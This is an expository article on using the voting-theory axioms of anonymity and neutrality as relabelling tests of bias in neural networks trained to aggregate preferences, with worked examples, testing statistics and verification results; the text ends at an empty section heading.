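# Anonymity and Neutrality as Tests of Bias in Learned Systems

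## Anonymity and neutrality in voting theory

Voting theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Two of its basic conditions concern equal treatment. Anonymity requires that the result not depend on who cast which vote, and neutrality requires that it not depend on what the options are called. Both are conditions on a function, regardless of who or what computes it, so they apply to a neural network that combines preferences as well as to a clerk counting ballots. Researchers have therefore begun to use them as tests of bias in trained models.

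### One election, three rules

Suppose that the seven members of a choir have to choose a city for their summer tour. The members are the voters. The cities, Antwerp, Bologna and Cork, are the alternatives. Each member ranks the cities:

| | Members 1, 2, 3 | Members 4, 5 | Member 6 | Member 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Antwerp | Bologna | Cork | Cork |
| Second | Bologna | Cork | Antwerp | Bologna |
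| Third | Cork | Antwerp | Bologna | Antwerp |

A profile lists each voter's ranking of the alternatives. A voting rule is a function that takes a profile and returns the winning alternative, or several alternatives if they tie. A voter can be anyone or anything whose preference is an input to the decision, such as an annotator who rates chatbot answers, and an alternative can be an answer or a job applicant.

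Plurality counts first places and nothing else. Antwerp has three, Bologna and Cork have two each, so Antwerp wins.

With m alternatives, the Borda rule gives each voter's favourite m − 1 points, the next m − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. Here a first place is worth 2 points and a second place 1, so Bologna wins with 8 points, ahead of Antwerp with 7 and Cork with 6.

Copeland's rule scores each alternative by the number of rivals it beats in head-to-head majority contests, minus the number that beat it. Antwerp beats Bologna by 4 to 3, Bologna beats Cork by 5 to 2, and Cork beats Antwerp by 4 to 3. Each city has one win and one loss, so all three score 0 and tie.

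(The choir is a scaled-down version of a 304-voter election in Zwicker (2016), *Introduction to the Theory of Voting*, on which the three rules come apart in the same way.)

These rules all look sensible but give three different results, so the appeal of a counting method is a poor basis for judging a rule. Zwicker adds that several methods, some more appealing than others, can often compute the same function. Voting theorists therefore judge rules by axioms, which are exact properties of the function from profiles to winners, regardless of how it is computed. This approach suits neural networks because their inputs and outputs are easy to observe, while their inner workings are hard to read.

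### The two axioms

Write P = (P₁, …, Pₙ) for a profile of n rankings and F for a voting rule. A permutation π of the voters hands the same ballots to different owners: π(P) = (P_π(1), …, P_π(n)). The rule F is anonymous if, for every profile P and every permutation π of the voters,

F(π(P)) = F(P).

If members 1 and 7 trade ballots, Antwerp still has three first places and 7 Borda points, and the head-to-head results stay the same, so none of the three rules changes its result. Under the rule "member 1 decides", however, the choir would now go to Cork instead of Antwerp. A rule that counts member 1's ballot twice also violates anonymity, though less severely. Checking trades between two voters is enough to test for anonymity, because any reshuffling of ballots is a series of such trades. An anonymous rule can use only the number of voters who submitted each ranking (3, 2, 1 and 1 in the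 table).

For neutrality, take a permutation σ of the alternatives and apply it inside every ranking, which gives the profile σ(P). The rule F is neutral if, for every profile P and every permutation σ of the alternatives,

F(σ(P)) = σ(F(P)).

Let σ exchange Antwerp and Bologna. On all seven ballots, "Bologna" now stands where "Antwerp" stood, and the other way round. Plurality chose Antwerp before, so it must choose Bologna now; Borda must go from Bologna to Antwerp; Copeland must still return all three cities. All of this happens. But suppose the choir uses Copeland and breaks ties alphabetically. The result is Antwerp on the original ballots and Antwerp again on the relabelled ones, where neutrality requires Bologna. The alphabet has decided the tour. (A fixed tie-break is the easy way to get a single winner every time, and it can cost a rule one of the axioms.)

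The two equations differ on the right-hand side because anonymity is an invariance, meaning that the output stays the same when the input changes, while neutrality is an equivariance, meaning that the output changes in step with the input. Requiring invariance when the cities swap names would be wrong, since it would send the choir to Bologna whether the winning pattern of support belonged to "Bologna" or to "Antwerp". A clerk can remove the voters' names from the ballots before counting without losing anything an anonymous rule needs, but must keep the names of the cities because the result has to name one. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2025) expresses this distinction in terms of symmetry groups, which machine-learning researchers use for images and graphs: a network that votes should be invariant under permutations of the voters and equivariant under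 permutations of the alternatives.

Anonymity and neutrality are weak axioms, since a rule can treat voters and alternatives equally and still make terrible decisions. A rule that declares every alternative a winner on every profile satisfies both. So does "reverse Borda", which elects the alternative with the lowest Borda score.

Violating anonymity or neutrality is not always a mistake. Zwicker points to legislatures, where a constitutional amendment may need a supermajority. That rule is not neutral, because it deliberately favours the status quo. If two chambers must both approve a law, the rule is not anonymous, because a member of one chamber is not interchangeable with a member of the other. The UN Security Council's voting rule is not anonymous either, because only the five permanent members have a veto.

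### May's theorem

May's theorem, from *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952), states that with two alternatives, majority rule (with a tie when support is equal) is the only voting rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and one further condition, positive responsiveness. A rule is positively responsive if, whenever an alternative wins or ties and one voter then shifts towards it, that alternative becomes the sole winner.

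The proof is short enough to work through using the choir. With Cork off the ballot, members 1, 2, 3 and 6 prefer Antwerp, and members 4, 5 and 7 prefer Bologna. May's setting allows indifference, so we can suppose for now that member 6 is indifferent. Each city then has three supporters.

The rule cannot choose Antwerp here. If it did, neutrality would require Bologna to win when the two names are exchanged on every ballot. But the relabelled profile still has three ballots for Antwerp, three for Bologna and one indifferent. It differs from the original only in who cast which ballot, so anonymity would require Antwerp to win again, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out Bologna, so the result must be a tie.

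If member 6 now votes for Antwerp, positive responsiveness turns the tie into a win for Antwerp, and Antwerp still wins if it gains more supporters. Any lead can be built from a tie one voter at a time, so Antwerp wins whenever it has more support than Bologna. By neutrality, the same holds for Bologna, so the rule is majority rule.

None of the conditions is redundant. In slides that go through May's paper and share its title, Hansen (2009) gives, for each condition, a rule that breaks only that condition. Majority voting in which one person's vote counts twice fails only anonymity. A two-thirds threshold for one of the two alternatives fails only neutrality. A rule that returns a tie unless everyone agrees fails only positive responsiveness.

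With three or more alternatives, the theorem's three conditions no longer pick out a single rule. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, observe that many rules then meet them, including, when no voter is indifferent, every points system like Borda in which a higher place always earns strictly more points. Getting close to a unique rule again requires more axioms, which Holliday and Pacuit (2023) add for three alternatives in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*. One is that a new voter who ranks a winner first must not make it lose. Another limits spoilers, which are losing alternatives whose presence prevents another from winning. Together with a few less controversial conditions, these axioms require the rule to choose among the winners under Minimax, which elects the alternative whose worst head-to-head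 defeat is smallest.

On the choir's ballots, Antwerp's worst defeat is by one vote, Bologna's by one and Cork's by three, so Minimax returns Antwerp and Bologna. This is the fourth rule and the fourth different result, yet all four rules are anonymous and neutral. The two axioms may leave every outcome open on a single profile, but they fix how the outcomes on a profile and its relabelled copies must be related. A tester can therefore check whether a model satisfies them without first deciding which rule is right.

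### A trained model as a voting rule

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. To make it a voting rule, one has to translate at both ends, and Hornischer and Terzopoulou write the result as

F_w(P) = d(f_w(e(P))).

Here e encodes the profile as numbers, f_w is the network with trained weights w, and d decodes the network's output into a set of winners. In the simplest version, e turns each entry in a ranking into a string of zeros with a single 1, whose position marks the alternative, and joins these strings voter by voter. The network returns a score for each alternative, d rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, and every alternative above 0.5 wins.

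One example has eight voters and five alternatives, *a* to *e*. A trained network scored *a* at 0.51, *b* at 0.49 and the rest at 0.4 or lower, so *a* won alone. On the same ballots, Borda and Copeland elect *b*, and Plurality returns a tie between *a* and *e*. The network's result matches none of these because it had learned a new voting rule.

Such a rule can violate the axioms in a way that Borda cannot. Borda's formula doesn't use voters' identities, but in the plain encoding, member 1's ballot and member 7's ballot go to different inputs with different weights. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of learned voting rules and auctions, warn that fixed voter positions put anonymity at risk and that numbering the candidates can do the same to neutrality. *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) likewise warns that nothing in the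 design of a plain network that receives the profile as one long list guarantees either axiom. Training may still produce equal treatment, but someone has to check whether it did.

Few deployed models take in ballots, but many combine preferences, and the voting can happen during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of shaping a chatbot's behaviour, annotators judge sample answers, and developers train a "reward model" to predict how desirable an answer is. In voting terms, the annotators are voters, the answers are alternatives, and the reward model's scores are the collective verdict. Developers seldom describe it this way, and according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the usual methods treat disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared truth. Yet any method that merges conflicting judgements is an aggregation rule,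 whatever its designers call it, and An and Du report that the common training objectives amount to particular voting rules, most notably Borda.

A finished system can also take people's preferences as input while it runs. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, model such a system as f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is the user's request, each Pᵢ is the stated preference of one stakeholder, and Y is the output. For any fixed X, f is a voting rule. Their example is a chatbot that advises school pupils on what to study, with education authorities, parents' associations and universities as stakeholders. They have reservations about requiring anonymity here, because some stakeholders have more at stake and may deserve more weight. They also point out that a system that ignores every stakeholder is perfectly anonymous, and say that many current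 systems come close to doing this.

Some inputs contain no voters, as when an employer asks a language model which of two applications is better, or a developer has it grade two answers. The options have labels and an order, and one can exchange these without changing the content. The model's choice should then follow the content. This stretches the textbook definition, since the material being compared replaces the profile, but the equation for neutrality stays the same. Anonymity does not apply because there are no voters to exchange.

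### The axioms as definitions of bias and fairness

Hornischer and Terzopoulou propose reading the axioms as mathematical versions of two notions that machine-learning researchers often leave imprecise. Anonymity formalises the absence of bias towards particular individuals, and neutrality formalises fairness in the sense of treating all alternatives equally. Since one can compute whether a network satisfies either axiom on a given profile, an experiment can refute the claim that a network is biased.

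Work before this proposal also connected the axioms to fairness, but the vocabulary is not settled, so the equations are a more reliable guide than the labels. A set of course slides, *Social choice*, glosses anonymity as "Fairness for the voters", while *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* groups both axioms under fairness.

The two equations also show how narrow the proposed sense of "bias" is. Anonymity protects voters, the people whose preferences go into the decision. When a model ranks job applicants, the applicants are alternatives, so a model that favours one of them because of a name violates neutrality, no matter how fairly it weighs the hiring committee's opinions. Neither equation contains a group or a rate, whereas statistical fairness metrics compare rates between groups.

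## How to test a trained model for the two axioms

One can test a trained model for anonymity or neutrality by running it on a profile and on relabelled copies of that profile, then comparing the outputs. The test does not require access to the model's weights.

1. Draw a profile P from some distribution of profiles, run the model on it and record the winners F(P).
2. Draw a relabelling at random. For anonymity, this is a permutation π that deals out the same ballots to different voters. For neutrality, it is a permutation σ that changes the names of the alternatives on every ballot.
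3. Run the model on the relabelled profile.
4. When testing neutrality, undo the relabelling on the output by applying σ⁻¹ to the winners. When testing anonymity, leave the output as it is.
5. Compare the result with F(P). Any difference is a violation.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for k relabellings. The profile passes if none of them produced a violation.
7. Repeat steps 1 to 6 for N profiles and report the share that passed. This share is the satisfaction degree.

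In step 4, it is easy to apply σ by mistake instead of σ⁻¹. The code still gives the right answer if σ only swaps two names, because σ is then its own inverse. But if σ turns *a* into *b*, *b* into *c* and *c* into *a*, the code reports violations by neutral rules. Running the test first on Borda, which must score 100% on both axioms, is a quick way to find such a bug.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou, who introduced the satisfaction degree as a measure for voting networks, drew 400 profiles and tried 50 relabellings of each. This required 20,400 runs of the network per axiom, and they ran all their experiments on a laptop.

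### The smallest case

Take two voters and two alternatives, *a* and *b*. A ballot is then just a first choice, and there are four profiles. Write *ab* for the profile in which voter 1 chooses *a* and voter 2 chooses *b*, and suppose that all four are equally likely. Here are the winners under two rules:

| Profile | Majority, ties to *a* | Voter 1 decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *aa* | *a* | *a* |
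| *ab* | *a* | *a* |
| *ba* | *a* | *b* |
| *bb* | *b* | *b* |

To test anonymity, we exchange the two voters, which swaps *ab* and *ba* and leaves *aa* and *bb* unchanged. "Majority, ties to *a*" elects *a* on both *ab* and *ba*, so it passes on all four profiles and scores 100%. "Voter 1 decides" elects different winners on *ab* and *ba*, so it fails on both and scores 50%.

The neutrality test swaps the names *a* and *b*. This exchanges *aa* with *bb* and *ab* with *ba*, and the winner must change each time. Under "voter 1 decides", the winner changes for all four profiles, so the rule scores 100%. "Majority, ties to *a*" scores 50% because its winner changes between *aa* and *bb*, but it elects *a* for both *ab* and *ba*.

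With a third voter, "majority, ties to *a*" scores 100% on both axioms, because three voters cannot tie over two alternatives. The rule is still biased towards *a*, but no profile in the sample shows it. With ten voters, 252 of the 1,024 profiles are ties, so the neutrality score is 75%. If each of the ten voters instead favours *a* with 80% probability, ties become rare and the score rises to 97%.

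A satisfaction degree therefore depends on both the rule and the distribution of profiles, and means little unless the distribution is given. Hornischer and Terzopoulou used four distributions. The simplest, impartial culture, makes every ranking equally likely for every voter. Another, the Mallows distribution, clusters the rankings around a shared one. They also varied the size of the election, in most experiments from 1 to 55 voters and from 1 to 5 alternatives. If the number of alternatives was drawn uniformly, a fifth of the profiles had only one. Any deterministic network passes both tests on such a profile, because relabelling the voters or the alternative changes nothing.

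Some researchers see the dependence on profiles as an advantage. An and Du report an argument by Caiata, Armstrong and Larson that a yes-or-no verdict over all conceivable profiles can mislead, and that how often violations occur on realistic profiles is more informative about a deployed system. That is reasonable for comparing systems, but an average can hide where the violations occur. For example, the rule "majority, ties to *a*" violates neutrality only on ties, where its bias decides the winner.

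### Sampling error

With five alternatives there are 5! = 120 ways to permute the names, and a tester can try them all. With 55 voters there are 55! ways to deal out the ballots, about 10⁷³, so the tester has to sample. Suppose that on some profile a fraction p of the relabellings break the axiom. Then k independent random relabellings all miss the problem with probability

(1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 2% and k = 50, about 36% of such profiles would pass. Getting this below 5% takes 149 relabellings. For neutrality with five alternatives, trying all 120 permutations is better than sampling. It is certain to find a violation that only one permutation exposes, whereas 50 random draws would miss it about two times in three.

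If the model is deterministic, every recorded violation is real, but this error lets some profiles pass that should have failed. The measured satisfaction degree is therefore too high on average, and it falls as k rises. Two scores are comparable only if the testers used the same k.

Testing anonymity by swapping two voters' ballots at a time, which takes 1,485 swaps per profile for 55 voters, is enough if the tester covers every profile, but not if the tester checks only one. Suppose a rule for four voters elects *b* if voters 1 and 2 both choose it, and otherwise elects *a*. On the profile *aabb*, the winner is *a*, and no single swap changes this because voter 1 or voter 2 still has a ballot for *a*. Rearranging the ballots as *bbaa* makes *b* win. A random reordering of the ballots does this one time in six, so 50 of them would almost certainly show that the rule violates anonymity.

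Sampling the profiles adds a second error, which can raise or lower the score. With 400 profiles and a score between 50% and 80%, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 4 or 5 percentage points. If all 400 profiles pass, up to about 0.75% of the profiles in the distribution could still fail the same test. Small differences between systems are not very reliable. In one comparison by Hornischer and Terzopoulou, a known voting rule beat their best network by less than a point on average over five axioms, but the order reversed when they averaged five runs of the evaluation.

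### What to count

The satisfaction degree is a strict measure, because a single violation in 50 attempts fails the whole profile. A tester can also report the share of all relabellings that produce a violation, which can be much lower than the share of profiles that fail. For example, suppose there are three voters and two alternatives, and the rule always picks voter 1's choice. If the tester tries every relabelling, the rule passes anonymity only on the 2 of 8 profiles where all three voters agree, so 75% of profiles fail. But only a third of relabellings change the winner, because a random relabelling leaves voter 1's ballot in place a third of the time, and when it doesn't, the new ballot often names the same alternative.

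For a network that errs on 1% of relabellings, evenly over all profiles, the gap is wider still: only about 60% of its profiles would pass all 50 relabellings. Hornischer and Terzopoulou note about their own results that accuracy requires one correct answer per profile, whereas the axiom tests require consistency over 50 relabelled copies, so axiom satisfaction should be expected to be lower than accuracy. Both ways of counting are valid. The rate per relabelling estimates how often an arbitrary change of names would affect an outcome, and the rate per profile estimates how many elections such a change could affect.

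Both counts look only at the winners, and so ignore how far the model's scores moved. In a network that elects every alternative scoring above 0.5, a relabelling that moves an alternative from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the result, while one that moves it from 0.99 to 0.60 does not, although the second shift is much larger. To measure its size, one can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a probability distribution q lies from another, p:

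KL(p, q) = Σ p log(p/q).

The divergence is zero when the two are identical. If we read each score as the probability that the alternative wins, the divergence is 0.0008 for the first shift and 0.46 for the second. Averaging it over sampled relabellings gives a graded measure of anonymity, which Hornischer and Terzopoulou also use as a training penalty. For neutrality, the tester has to move the scores back to their original names before comparing them. A tester who can see the scores should report the shift alongside the counts, since it reveals dependence on labels that has not yet changed a winner.

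### Systems with random outputs

A system that uses majority rule and breaks ties with a fair coin treats both voters and both alternatives equally. But it would fail the test above almost at once on the profile *ab*, because two runs disagree half the time even on the same input.

For a random system, F(P) is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the axioms apply to that distribution. Anonymity requires the probabilities to stay the same when voters trade ballots. Neutrality requires that if any two candidates swap names on every ballot, their probabilities swap too. Some learned rules, such as An and Du's DeepVoting, output a distribution over the candidates, so a tester can compare the probabilities directly.

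If the system's output varies between runs, the tester can run it many times on the profile and many times on the relabelled copy, and compare how often each outcome occurs. If an alternative wins about half the time, an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 5 percentage points requires about 1,600 runs on each copy, at the usual 5% significance level. At that level, about 20 of 400 profiles will seem to violate the axiom by chance, so the tester should compare the number of apparent violations with the number that arises when both sets of runs use the same input.

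Fixing the random seed, so that the coin always falls the same way, can create apparent violations where none exist. If heads means "the first alternative on the list", the same seed elects *a* on both *ab* and *ba*, and the rule appears to favour *a*.

### Vacuous passes

A system that ignores every voter passes the anonymity test. It fails the neutrality test if it always returns *a*, but passes if it always returns all the alternatives or none of them. Empty results are a practical risk for networks with a winning threshold of 0.5, because every score may fall below it. Hornischer and Terzopoulou note that a network can satisfy axioms vacuously by naming no winner, and they penalised empty results when training on the axioms.

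The same problem occurs outside voting when a classifier is required to give any two sufficiently similar inputs the same label. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, observe that only a degenerate network, one that gives every input the same label, can meet this requirement, because any other network has a boundary between labels with similar inputs on either side. They therefore apply the requirement only where the network is confident.

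A voting test needs a different control, namely evidence that the ballots affect the outcome. The relevant axiom is non-imposition, which requires that every possible result occur on some profile. More relabelling will not establish it. Beckert, Bormer and colleagues explain in *Automated Verification for Functional and Relational Properties of Voting Rules* that conditions such as anonymity concern all pairs of runs, whereas non-imposition concerns the existence of particular runs. Testing is well suited to non-imposition because one example of each result is enough to establish it. The easiest examples to try are unanimous profiles. For each alternative, the tester makes it every voter's favourite and checks whether it wins alone. A report of the satisfaction degree should include the outcome of this check and the share of profiles with no winner or with all alternatives winning.

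### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers have used tests of this kind since the 1990s because, for many programs, nobody knows the correct output. They call this the oracle problem. *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (2021) traces the method, known as metamorphic testing, to a 1998 proposal by Chen and colleagues. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, and checks whether it does. The predicted link between the two runs is a metamorphic relation. According to the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), researchers have widely studied these relations as an answer to the oracle problem in machine learning.

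The relabelling test is a metamorphic test whose relations come from voting theory. This helps because finding suitable relations is the main difficulty of metamorphic testing, according to *Discovering Boundary Values*. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) collects 21 relations from the literature, which already include permuting the elements of a set, the attributes and the class labels.

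*Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers* (2019) includes two relations that look almost exactly like the axioms. Permuting the order of the attributes should not change the predictions, and permuting the class labels should permute the predictions in the same way. But the tester relabels the training data as well as the test data and builds a new model, so the test checks the learning algorithm. An algorithm can pass while every model it produces is biased, as long as the bias follows the labels. For example, if training on data that favour *a* produces a model that favours *a*, renaming *a* as *b* in all the data produces a new model that favours *b*. The voting axioms concern the trained function, so the relabelling test must keep the weights fixed and change only the input.

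### From tests to proofs

One violation proves that a deterministic model fails the axiom, because the axiom covers every profile and every relabelling. Anyone can confirm the violation by rerunning the two inputs. Passing every test in a sample doesn't prove that the model satisfies the axiom, since 55 voters and five alternatives give about 10¹¹⁴ profiles, of which a tester might try 400. An and Du warn that axioms often restrict behaviour on rare profiles, which a sample may never contain. They also describe a related failure in learned auctions, where developers estimate how much a bidder could gain by lying. If the search for profitable lies is weak, the estimate is too low and the auction looks safer than it is.

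Formal verification aims to provide the missing guarantee. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which a verifier searches a whole region of inputs for a counterexample and proves the property for that region if it can establish that none exists. Anonymity and neutrality are harder to verify because each relates two runs of the model. Computer scientists call such conditions hyperproperties. The standard technique for proving them is self-composition, which involves joining two copies of the program, giving them related inputs, and proving a statement about the combined output.

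This works well for conventional voting software. Beckert and colleagues took a short program for Plurality and ran two copies on lists of ballots that were identical except that two ballots had traded places. Testing one trade is enough because the proof covers every profile, and any reordering is a series of trades. They then interleaved the copies so that both count in step. The two tallies agree until the first traded ballot, differ by at most one vote per candidate until the second, and agree from then on, so both copies choose the winner from the same totals. An automatic checker verified this for elections of up to about 10 candidates and 25 ballots within a 30-minute limit. With a semi-automatic prover, they proved both anonymity and neutrality for Plurality, Borda and two other rules, for any number of voters and candidates.

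Proving anonymity also reduces the computation needed for other checks, because they then have to cover only one ordering of each collection of ballots. Beckert and colleagues used this to verify that a candidate with an absolute majority always wins. With 10 candidates, they could check elections of up to 100 ballots, compared with about 20 before.

Mehta and Hsu (2025), in *A Hoare Logic for Symmetry Properties*, built a logic for such proofs that tracks, statement by statement, how relabelling the input changes the program's variables. Their tool took 3.3 seconds to prove that a two-candidate voting program with 20 voters is anonymous. There are about 2 × 10¹⁸ permutations of 20 voters, but the tool only has to handle a few that can be combined to produce all the others. The two-voter version in the paper gives ties to the second candidate. This is the mirror image of "majority, ties to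 *a*", so the proof of anonymity is correct, but the program would still fail a neutrality test on every tie.

A trained network does a large amount of arithmetic with learned weights and has no counting loop whose steps one can follow. The axioms are fairly easy to state for such a network. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives permutation invariance and permutation equivariance as examples of formal specifications. Proving that a network satisfies them is harder. According to *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023), researchers in 2017 found it infeasible to verify, across a network's whole input space, even that small changes to an input never alter the output, though later tools made such checks possible.

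The closest results concern fairness. *CertiFair* (2022) checks whether similar people receive the same decision. It treats this requirement as a hyperproperty and tests it on a "product network" made of two copies of the original. Athavale and colleagues used the same construction to test whether changing a person's gender, age or ethnicity could change a network's decision. For a network trained on German credit data, they proved in about 11 seconds that changing gender or age could not change the decision when the network's confidence was above 0.5. For a network trained on data from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, they found counterexamples for ethnicity even at a confidence of 0.99. They obtained a proof only at 0.999, and it took almost three hours. These networks had at most 50 neurons, whereas the simplest of Hornischer and Terzopoulou's voting networks has 512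 in its hidden layers alone.

Proving a property for one input at a time takes less computation. On US census data, the verification tool *NNV3* (2026) proved for 87 to 89% of the people tested that changing the sensitive attribute would not change the prediction, in under a second each. The equivalent for voting would be a certificate for a single profile. With five alternatives, trying all 120 relabellings already certifies neutrality for a profile, but a certificate of anonymity with 55 voters would have to cover 10⁷³ cases. An and Du list certifying either axiom for a learned voting rule "beyond finite-sample testing" as an open problem.

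## What neural networks trained on elections get wrong

When researchers train a neural network to copy a voting rule, they usually measure success by accuracy, the share of test elections in which the network names the same winners as the rule. Hornischer and Terzopoulou also ran relabelling tests on networks that had learned Plurality, Borda or Copeland from examples. Most of the networks' answers were right. All three rules satisfy anonymity and neutrality on every profile, but the networks often violated neutrality, and most of them also violated anonymity.

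### Copying one rule and resembling another

In *Neural networks would ‘vote’ according to Borda’s Rule*, Burka, Puppe and colleagues (2016) asked which known voting rule a trained network resembles. They trained very small networks on elections with 7 to 11 voters and 3 to 5 alternatives, and recorded each ballot as answers to pairwise questions. With four alternatives, the questions are whether the voter prefers *a* to *b*, *a* to *c*, *a* to *d*, *b* to *c*, *b* to *d* and *c* to *d*, so the ranking *a*, *d*, *b*, *c* becomes 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Some networks learned from Borda winners, some from Plurality winners, and some from Condorcet winners (alternatives that beat every rival head to head). On new elections, the networks chose the Borda winner most often, whichever kind of winner they had learned from.

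The encoding may be part of the reason. An alternative's Borda score is the number of pairwise questions answered in its favour across all ballots, so a network that adds up its inputs is already close to Borda. An and Du likewise suspect that common encodings and training methods lead networks to learn such simple rules. The amount of data also matters. In later experiments by the same team, which Hornischer and Terzopoulou summarise, networks trained on Condorcet winners were closest to Borda with up to 1,000 examples, but closest to Copeland with more.

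In those later experiments, a network trained on Plurality, with seven voters and three alternatives, agreed with Plurality in 86% of elections and with Borda in 95%. The two rules usually elect the same alternative, so accuracy is weak evidence of which rule a network has learned. A network that learned Borda by mistake would still pass both relabelling tests, because Borda is anonymous and neutral.

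### Three ways to read a profile

Numbering the alternatives worked badly, so Hornischer and Terzopoulou represented each one as a string of zeros with a single 1, an encoding they took from Anil and Bao's *Learning to Elect*. The networks accepted up to 77 voters and seven alternatives, so each string had seven digits, and an empty place on a ballot became 0000000. This took 77 × 7 × 7 = 3,773 inputs. The choir's election, with seven voters and three cities, would set 21 of these to 1 and the rest to 0.

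The simplest of the three architectures was a multi-layer perceptron, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. It takes the 3,773 numbers as one long list, so it has to learn from data that voter 5 and voter 60 count equally. (The paper describes four hidden layers of 128 neurons, but the total it gives, 500,487 parameters, is exactly that of a network with two.)

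The second was a convolutional network, a type designed for images. It treats the profile as a picture in which each column is a voter, each row is a place in the ranking, and each pixel's colour is the alternative ranked there. One filter scans five consecutive places on a single ballot. Another scans the same place on the ballots of five neighbouring voters, although the order of voters has no meaning in an anonymous election. Sorting the ballots beforehand to put similar rankings side by side did not reliably help.

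Hornischer and Terzopoulou designed the third, the word-embedding classifier, to be anonymous. It treats the profile as a sentence and each ranking as a word, with 5,913 possible rankings of up to seven alternatives. The word2vec algorithm turns each ranking into a list of 200 numbers, giving similar lists to rankings that appear in similar contexts. The classifier averages these lists over all ballots and passes the average to a small perceptron. The average does not depend on the order of the ballots, so trading ballots between voters cannot change the result.

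Neutrality has no similar protection. When candidates *a* and *b* swap names, the word *abc* becomes the word *bac*, which has its own vector. The classifier has to learn from examples how the two words are related, and do the same for thousands of other rankings.

### High accuracy, many violations

The researchers trained each architecture on each rule with each of four distributions of profiles, 36 combinations in all. The distributions were impartial culture, Mallows, Euclidean and urn. In the Euclidean distribution, voters and alternatives are random points on a plane, and voters prefer closer alternatives. In the urn distribution, voters draw rankings from an urn, and each draw adds more copies of the drawn ranking, so later voters tend to agree with earlier ones.

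For each election, a program drew the number of voters and alternatives at random, generated the ballots and computed the correct winners. Each network trained on 3 million such elections. The researchers then tested each axiom on 400 new profiles from the same distribution, with 50 relabellings of each.

The word-embedding classifier trained on Plurality shows the gap between accuracy and neutrality most clearly. It named exactly the right set of winners in 95.4% of elections, but its satisfaction degree for neutrality was 80.5%. Plurality itself scores 100% on both. In about one election in five, the classifier's result depended on what the alternatives were called.

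Accuracy fell a little and neutrality fell a lot for all three rules, all three architectures and all four distributions. The perceptron and the convolutional network also lost a lot of anonymity, though usually less than neutrality. The architectures were about equally accurate, and all of them copied Plurality best and Copeland worst.

These results come from a single random seed, so repeating the training could change the exact figures. A separate check on Plurality, with at most 55 voters and five alternatives, gives an idea of how much. The researchers divided 100,000 elections into ten parts and trained each architecture ten times, holding out a different part for testing each time. Average accuracy was 95.0% for the perceptron, 97.0% for the convolutional network and 98.8% for the word-embedding classifier, but individual runs of the classifier ranged from 95.8% to 99.9%.

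The networks did much better on the other axioms. The Pareto principle forbids electing an alternative if every voter prefers the same rival to it, and no network violated this. The principle is easy to satisfy because such an alternative is usually far from winning. Copeland always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Networks trained on it occasionally failed to elect that winner, but the loss was small.

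Some networks trained on Plurality elected Condorcet winners more often than Plurality does. In one case, the share was 79.75%, compared with 73.25% for Plurality. This is a copying error, even though it looks like an improvement, because the network's task was to copy Plurality. It fits the earlier finding that networks trained on Plurality drift towards Borda, which elects Condorcet winners more often.

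### Is the gap surprising?

Hornischer and Terzopoulou interpret their result in two ways. It could be surprisingly bad, because a network that copies a neutral rule so accurately should have learned the idea of the rule, including its neutrality. It could also be surprisingly good, because accuracy requires one right answer per profile, while the neutrality test requires 50.

A rough calculation helps to judge the second reading. If the classifier's errors were independent and each relabelled copy had a 4.6% chance of a wrong answer, only about 9% of profiles would be classified correctly in all 50 relabellings, but 80.5% were.

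Part of this difference arises because small elections have few distinct relabellings. With two alternatives there are only two, so the 50 random relabellings repeat the same two inputs. The table shows how many profiles would then be free of errors if errors on distinct copies were independent:

| Alternatives | Distinct relabellings | Profiles with no error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 100% (nothing to relabel) |
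| 2 | 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 24 | 37% |
| 5 | 120 | 14% |
| 6 | 720 | 10% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 9% |

The number of alternatives was equally likely to be anything from one to seven, so the average is about 48%. That is still far below 80.5%, though much closer than 9%. The errors must therefore cluster, with many on some profiles and none on most others.

We can also estimate how often the classifier is wrong on relabelled copies of the profiles that failed. Under impartial culture, a relabelled copy is exactly as likely as the original, so the classifier should be wrong on about 4.6% of copies overall. If all these errors fell on copies of the 19.5% of profiles that failed, it would be wrong on about 24% of those copies. On average, then, it gives the right answer for at least three quarters of them, so it has learned most of the rule, although its answers on certain profiles depend on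 the names.

The second reading also makes the test sound harder than it is. A network can pass by giving consistent answers across the 50 copies, even if those answers are wrong, so the network that learned Borda instead of Plurality would score 100%.

A single small fault can produce a gap of this size. For example, a rule might work like Plurality, except that *a* wins alone whenever it ties for first place. If there are seven alternatives, every tie is between two of them, and all pairs are equally likely, then *a* is in two sevenths of the ties, and the rule gets only those elections wrong. But every tied profile fails the neutrality test, because relabelling can move *a* into or out of the tie. If 16.1% of elections are ties, the rule loses 4.6 points of accuracy and 16.1 points of neutrality.

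The real classifier may have different faults, but they are likely to appear in close elections. With 77 voters, one ballot can decide a Plurality election, so a slight bias toward one name is enough to change the result. Sorting the failed profiles by the winner's margin would show whether this happens.

### Do the networks favour anonymity?

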